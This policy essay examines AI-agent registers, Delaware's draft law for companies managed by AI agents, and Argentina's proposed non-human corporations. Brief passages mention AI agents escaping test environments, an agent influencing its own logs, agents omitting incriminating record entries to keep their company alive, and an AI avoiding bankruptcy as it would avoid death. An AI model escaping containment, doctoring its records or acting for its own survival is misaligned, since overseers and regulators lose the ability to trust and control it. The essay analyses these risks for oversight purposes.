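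AI agents can now fill in much of the paperwork for registering a company. In 2026 the developers of ClawBank said that their agent, Manfred, had formed its own company in Ohio and obtained an employer identification number, which the IRS uses to identify businesses. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats this cautiously because the account comes from the developers, who said it was the first such case "to the company's knowledge". Even if the agent completed every form, the IRS application requires a responsible party, normally a human with a taxpayer number. Ohio also requires a company to name a person or business that can receive legal papers for it.

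The business-banking company Meow describes a similar process in its promotional article *Form Your LLC in Claude*. An agent filed the papers for a Delaware company and applied for its tax number, and the owner's only manual step was to prove his identity on his phone. Both processes should still be traceable to a human, which makes them less alarming. But an owner could use such a process to form 50 companies quickly, and identity checks would show that they share an owner only if every company names the same person.

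### Shutting out unlisted agents

An agent register that is only a list works best when owners have nothing to hide, because a dishonest owner can leave an agent off it and the agent will work just as well. Registration affects such an owner only if the agent needs it to do something the owner wants.

One approach is to reward registration. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, published in June 2026, would create a register of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). Registered agents would gain access to online platforms with more than 50 million American customers, and the platforms couldn't unreasonably block them (Biometric Update, *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*). The law professor Goodman points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray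 into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that the scheme needs things that don't exist yet, such as agents with enforceable duties to their users. The scheme covers agents that act for consumers, so the company's payments agent would have no reason to join.

Arbel and colleagues argue that rewards won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its registration, and some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Sometimes both sides of a deal want secrecy, as the owner and his cousin would. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to register before doing anything economically significant, and require businesses to check that an agent is registered. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system. Delaware's proposed test programme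 would also require companies run by AI agents to be admitted before they could operate.

The organisation doing the checking needs to have different interests from the owner. The consultancy would never turn away the company's agent, but the bank might, because the bank could lose its licence. An AI provider could also refuse to sell computing power to an unregistered customer.

A bank can't refuse an unregistered agent that logs in with its owner's password, because the bank can't tell the agent from the owner. The World Bank recommends that agents never use a person's login, but dishonest owners won't follow this advice. Lawmakers could make the loophole less attractive by treating anything done under an owner's login as the owner's own act, unless the owner can show that somebody stole the login. Owners could then no longer blame agents they hadn't registered, and honest owners would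 have a reason to register theirs.

Blocking also gives the state a lot of power. A wrong entry could, within seconds, stop a company from paying its suppliers, so owners would need a quick way to appeal. Poor identification can make blocking much broader than the state intends, too. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

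### Cost, privacy, evasion and open models

The computing cost of a register would probably be small, since web browsers already verify websites' identities billions of times a day with similar technology. Keeping the entries accurate would cost more, because somebody has to investigate the ones that look wrong. If 1% of America's 30 million businesses without staff filed a suspicious entry each year, officials would have 300,000 to investigate. A government could limit the work by requiring registration only for agents that make large payments or operate in fields such as finance and health care. Some owners would then split their payments to stay below the threshold, as Ecuadorian firms did with false invoices, but a bank can look for that pattern.

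Privacy is a stronger objection. If an agent shops, writes and books appointments for someone, anyone who repeatedly sees its identifier could track that person, much as advertisers do with cookies. Chan and colleagues also worry that governments could force deployers to reveal who uses a particular agent. Outsiders could even lose the kind of evidence they most need, because an employee who used an agent to contact a reporter might be traceable through its identifier.

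Arbel and colleagues reply that a register can work like a credit card. A shop learns that the card is valid, but only the bank knows who owns it, unless a court orders the bank to disclose the name. This protects people's privacy from shops better than from governments. A register limited to agents acting for companies would avoid much of this privacy problem and still cover the agents that a tax inspector cares about.

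An owner can also register agents in a country that requires little information, or run them from there without registering. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's registers if these meet minimum standards, and expect that large economies could start on their own. That seems plausible for payments, since a company that wants American customers will usually need a bank or card processor that will serve it there. But an American register is unlikely to reach a foreign agent that only writes false invoices, because such an agent needs no American account.

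Mandatory registration could harm open-weight models, because someone who runs a model at home has no deployer to issue an ID. Services that required IDs would lock these users out or push them towards the large AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt, a service that automated issuing security certificates to websites, as an example of how people could register agents they run themselves. They also think agents without IDs should still have access to services, perhaps with limits on what they can do. For example, an unregistered agent might be allowed to buy a train ticket but not to transfer $250,000.

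## Draft laws for companies run by AI agents

Delaware's legislators may soon consider a bill that would let an AI agent manage a company. In return, the company would have to document everything its agent does and name a human whom courts and officials could contact. Ordinary companies don't have to keep such detailed records, so an inspector might learn more from such a company than from the two-person company.

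### What the Delaware bill would create

By late 2025, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had formed a group to work out how the state could test AI agents in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025). The resulting bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is a 36-page draft dated 2 June.

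One draft law would create a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AIC has a single owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. It needs no directors, executives or employees. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it can do any lawful business except banking. The member generally isn't liable for the AIC's debts if the member keeps it adequately funded and doesn't use it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law.

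AICs could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised 30-month test programme in which each test could last up to two years. A committee that includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice would decide whom to admit. It could also exempt a company from state rules and licences if the agency in charge of them agreed. If a company were exempted from a licence, the agency would no longer keep a file on it.

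An AIC in the programme could test its business only with other organizations, not with individuals. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. Neither Luna's shop nor an agent-run Medvi could operate as an AIC during the test, because their customers are individuals. This restriction helps investigators a little, because business customers keep accounts and most shoppers don't.

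Individuals couldn't apply to join the programme either. The owner of the two-person company would have to form an entity such as a Delaware limited liability company (LLC) and make that the member. The AIC's public certificate would then name the LLC but not its owner. Officials would ask on the application form for a contact person and for any criminal convictions of the applicant's "key personnel", so they would probably find out who the owner was, but the public might not.

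As of 19 November 2026, no legislator had introduced the bill. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that the state's AI Commission still had questions about it. The legislature returns in January 2027, and the bill would need three-fifths of each house because it imposes a tax.

### What the company's records would prove

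Suppose the owner joins the programme, and his AIC's agent pays the $3 million to his cousin's consultancy. The table applies the five questions about independent evidence to each record that the draft would create.

| Record | Who can change it? | Does the holder have different interests from the owner? | Who must take part in falsifying it? | What would that cost? | Who can demand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
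| Signed record of each action | The owner | No | The owner alone | Little, unless somebody has a copy | The administrator and courts |
| Copies the administrator has taken | The administrator | Mostly | The owner before the copying, and an official too afterwards | Little before, a great deal afterwards | Other agencies can ask, and grand juries can subpoena it |
| Disclosure to a business partner | Each side can change only its own copy | Usually, but the cousin doesn't | The owner alone, though state files could contradict him | His place in the programme | Courts |
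| Summary of the agent's training | The owner | No | The owner alone | Almost nothing | The administrator and courts |
| Payment of the annual tax | The state | Yes | The owner and an official | More than the tax | The state already has it |

The signed record is the most ambitious of these. The manager must document "any action" it takes, and the member must document its own actions. The member must also keep the records of the test, and the draft counts all input the agent receives as a record. If the owner told the agent to skip the usual checks on the consultancy, he would have to keep that message.

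The owner would also keep the record himself. Under the draft, he could sign it by attaching an electronic symbol, which need not reveal later changes as a hash chain would. The draft doesn't require anyone outside the company to hold a copy. If the owner deleted the record, the state could remove the company from the programme. But under the draft, failing "to observe formalities" doesn't by itself make a member liable for the company's debts, and a court might treat keeping the record as a formality.

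The owner could also wait, because he has to keep the records for only two years after leaving the programme. If he left in December 2028, he could delete them in December 2030, but the IRS would normally have until April 2032 to question the company's 2028 tax return.

The programme's administrator (the secretary of state or someone she chooses) could ask for any record, and the company would have to hand it over promptly. The administrator would see only what the owner provided, but the owner couldn't alter her copy afterwards. The draft would let her collect copies at random every few days but wouldn't require her to.

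Some descriptions of the plan include safeguards that are not in the June draft, though a later version may contain them. State representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee that worked on the bill, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs. An attorney who had actually read them would be a useful witness, although the company might argue that the attorney's advice was confidential. Fasken describes limits that the company would encode in its agent, which would have to check them before acting.

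Before dealing with another business, an AIC must disclose who its member is, its registration number, when the test ends and where to complain. A supplier could check the number with the state. These disclosures would make it easier for an unhappy supplier to alert the authorities, but they wouldn't help in the cousin's case, because the cousin has nothing to complain about.

The AIC's operating agreement, an internal document, must summarize the "structure, abilities, and training" of its agent. The member can change the agent without updating the summary as long as the summary stays correct. A summary that describes the agent only as "a large language model that can manage a business" will stay correct through almost any change. Investigators who wanted to restore the agent that paid the consultancy would need the exact model version and instructions, but the summary doesn't have to include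 either.

The annual tax is $1,000 for every AIC, regardless of its revenue or number of agents, so a payment shows only that the company still exists. The draft would also cancel any AIC that hadn't paid for three years, but this rule makes more sense in a permanent law, since the whole Act expires three years after it becomes law. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that she would like to move AICs into ordinary state law if the test goes well, according to Spotlight Delaware.

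### Presumed knowledge

The draft's presumptions about knowledge and intent replace evidence instead of creating it. A court would presume that the AIC knew any fact its agent possessed or could derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It would also presume that the agent intended whatever consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

If the company's files gave the cousin's home as the consultancy's address, the AIC would be presumed to know it, so nobody would have to find a bookkeeper who had noticed. This solves much of the problem of fraud cases in which no human knew what was happening. Because the presumption is a rule of law, it also doesn't depend on a record that the owner could falsify.

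But somebody would still have to prove what the agent did and which files it had, so a missing log would weaken the case. The presumption also covers only the agent and the AIC, not the member. To reach the member's own money, a victim might have to show that the member used the AIC for fraud or wilfully broke the law. The draft makes this somewhat easier by counting a violation as wilful if the member should have known the law prohibited the conduct. The best evidence of what the member knew would probably still be in the member's own records.

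The presumption could also be unfair to honest companies. An AI model trained on much of the internet can derive a great many facts, including obscure patents and old safety warnings that never came up in the deal. The company could probably try to rebut the presumption by rerunning the agent to see whether it used the fact, but the draft doesn't specify what would be enough. Fasken is also unsure how the presumptions would work in practice.

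### What reporters could see

Records that the committee or the administrator receives would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee and the administrator could share them with state and federal agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries, so the IRS could obtain the log but a reporter couldn't. Passing a complaint or the result of its investigation to another agency wouldn't make it a public record, and the company generally couldn't publish it either.

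Federal records such as the FDA's letter about Medvi would stay public, but the state's own file on an AIC would be closed to reporters. They would still have whatever the committee chose to publish and the certificate of formation, which gives the company's name, member, registered agent and purpose. The committee would have to publish a final report on the programme, but its interim reports could be limited to the number of applicants and the categories of business. If state lawyers took a company to court, more information would become public.

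The draft could let officials publish complaints and penalties while protecting trade secrets and customers' messages, which companies have good reason to keep private.

### The humans who remain

A member must designate an individual, called a member representative, to act for it. By accepting the position, the representative consents to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts in civil cases about the company. The draft doesn't require the representative to understand the business, supervise the agent or read its records.

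The owner could appoint himself and then claim the privilege against self-incrimination when investigators asked about the consultancy. Or he could pay an acquaintance to hold the title, and she could truthfully testify that she had never heard of the consultancy.

The company must also have a registered agent, a business that accepts legal papers for it. The agent must serve more than 50 organizations that aren't AICs and keep a real office in Delaware, with a human officer, director or managing agent generally there during working hours. Its staff would be fairly independent of the owner, who would be one of many clients. They would know the representative's name, address and phone number, and perhaps who paid their fee. They could help investigators find a witness, but they wouldn't have seen the cousin's invoices.

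Someone might learn more if the AI agent stopped working. The member would then have to manage the company until it appointed a new agent, which it would have to do within 30 days. During that time a human would probably have to look at the company's books.

Anyone who signs one of the company's official filings affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. But the draft lets an agent sign for the member and doesn't require that agent to be human. If an AI agent signed a false filing, prosecutors might have nobody to charge with perjury, although anyone who had it signed knowing it was false could owe damages.

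Company law has long dealt with nominee directors, who lend their names to companies that somebody else runs. In December 2009, Thai authorities found about 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons on a cargo plane that a New Zealand company, SP Trading, had leased. The company's only director was a young woman in Auckland who had lent her name to dozens of companies. She met New Zealand's legal requirement for a director but didn't run the company.

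Since 2015, New Zealand has required every company to have a director who lives there, or one who lives in Australia and is also a director of an Australian company. This makes a nominee director easier to find and question, but it doesn't give the nominee any more information to share.

Britain's rules for senior managers in finance, which have covered banks since 2016, do more to ensure that the person in charge knows what is going on. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must put each one's responsibilities in writing. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can penalize that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

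In 2023 a British regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. The regulator found that he had not made sure the bank supervised its supplier properly, and he couldn't excuse himself by saying that the supplier had done the work. Managers who face this kind of penalty have a reason to ask questions and keep proof of the answers, which makes them better witnesses.

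Delaware could require each AIC to have such a manager. She couldn't read all of the two million actions a day that 200 agents might log, but she could check the largest payments and ask who owned the consultancy. The manager couldn't be the owner or his brother, and the law would have to make it hard for the owner to fire her. Her salary might put off some applicants, since part of an AIC's appeal is having no staff to pay.

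### The dispute over the draft

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez make the main case for the bill. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which encodes law and regulation into AI systems and leads the partnership developing the plan with Delaware. They argue that agents will do business on their own whatever the state decides, and that a ban would push this activity offshore and onto anonymous networks, where no court could reach it. They would rather keep it at home, where it can be observed, money is set aside for claims, and officials can shut a company down.

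Nay argued in 2023 that the law of several states doesn't clearly prevent an agent from running a company with no human in charge. If he is right, it makes sense to compare an AIC with an ordinary LLC run by an agent, which has no duty to log what the agent does. By that standard, the draft is an improvement for inspectors.

Because Delaware's programme would be voluntary, it would mostly attract owners who don't mind being observed. An owner who wants to hide payments to his cousin could keep his ordinary company, which already limits his liability, and companies that might have moved offshore could still do so. Delaware might therefore learn a lot about how agents fail, but not much about how dishonest owners would use them.

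The draft's principal author, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. Many critics object to that shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thinks the most likely outcome is an "overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. State representative Frank Burns expects the shield to encourage riskier models. It could also leave courts with less evidence, because owners whose own money is safe have less reason to watch what their agents do.

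Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, complained in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the state had "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm such companies might cause, and that nobody knew which companies the state would admit. The draft requires applicants to explain risks and how they would shut the agent down, but it lets the secretary of state set the minimum capital and leaves much of the reporting to later rules.

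James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, in late October, concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* reports that he demanded documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November. Comer also pointed out that officials were promising transparent AI companies while declining to explain the state's partnership with Norm Ai. Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September.

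Meyer questioned why a Kentucky congressman was writing to him days before an election, and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. The inquiry may not last long. Democrats take control of the House and its subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

The state also has a financial interest in the plan. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has described a new kind of company as a "huge benefit" to the state's finances. The test itself would raise very little, since about 20,000 AICs paying $1,000 each would add only 1% to that $2 billion. But the secretary of state would chair the committee, appoint two of its other nine voting members and choose the administrator. The secretary would therefore be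 promoting AICs while also being the official best placed to expose problems at them.

After AI agents repeatedly escaped from test environments, Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told WHYY that technical and regulatory sandboxes are different, "like a firewall and a fire code". He added that nobody suggests scrapping the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. Unlike a fire inspector, who can look at the wiring herself, Delaware's administrator would mostly rely on the agent's own records, which Fasken warns the agent may be able to influence.

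Delaware could reduce this problem by having each AIC's bank send statements straight to the administrator. It could also collect a hash of each log every day and ask the AI provider to confirm which model the company was using. These checks would take fairly little work in a small test programme, and much less than doing the same for every business in the country.

### Argentina's non-human corporations

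In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would replace the country's 1972 general companies law and create a "non-human corporation" operated by AI agents or robots. Futurism quoted President Javier Milei as writing that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". He also promised unregulated AI and low taxes.

Even the most autonomous kind of company under the bill needs a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). A human promoter must take on unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Companies subject to anti-money-laundering rules also need a human compliance officer. Congress had not passed the bill by early July.

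The compliance officer would probably be the most useful of these to an investigator, because her job is to ask where money comes from and where it goes. The promoter has a strong reason to understand the company when it starts, but may know nothing about a payment it makes three years later. However, a company like the one that paid the consultancy might have no compliance officer, because money-laundering rules tend to cover businesses such as banks and not ordinary online shops.

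The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected in the Financial Times that legal personhood would give AI agents "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). He also argued that courts can jail human executives for their crimes but can't jail an AI system, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*.

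In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), Milei replies that greater risks strengthen the case for legal personhood. If an AI cheats him, he would rather have a company with assets to claim against than nothing. He notes that humans look for loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing corporations after Enron. Harari thinks an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. Milei finds this contradictory, because that fear should make AI companies more careful to obey the law than human ones.

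Milei is right that victims need somebody to sue, and an AI company with assets is better for them than an anonymous program. His argument about bankruptcy is weaker because, as a column in Mint points out, fines and dissolution deter a company when people lose money and jobs, whereas an AI without a sense of ownership feels nothing when it loses its assets. And if agents did work hard to keep their company in business, they would have a reason to leave incriminating entries out of its records.

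Enron is also an awkward example for Milei. Its former finance chief, Andrew Fastow, pleaded guilty and testified against its two top executives, and a jury convicted both in 2006. A non-human corporation could have assets for the victims of a similar fraud to claim, but it might have nobody like Fastow to explain how the fraud worked.
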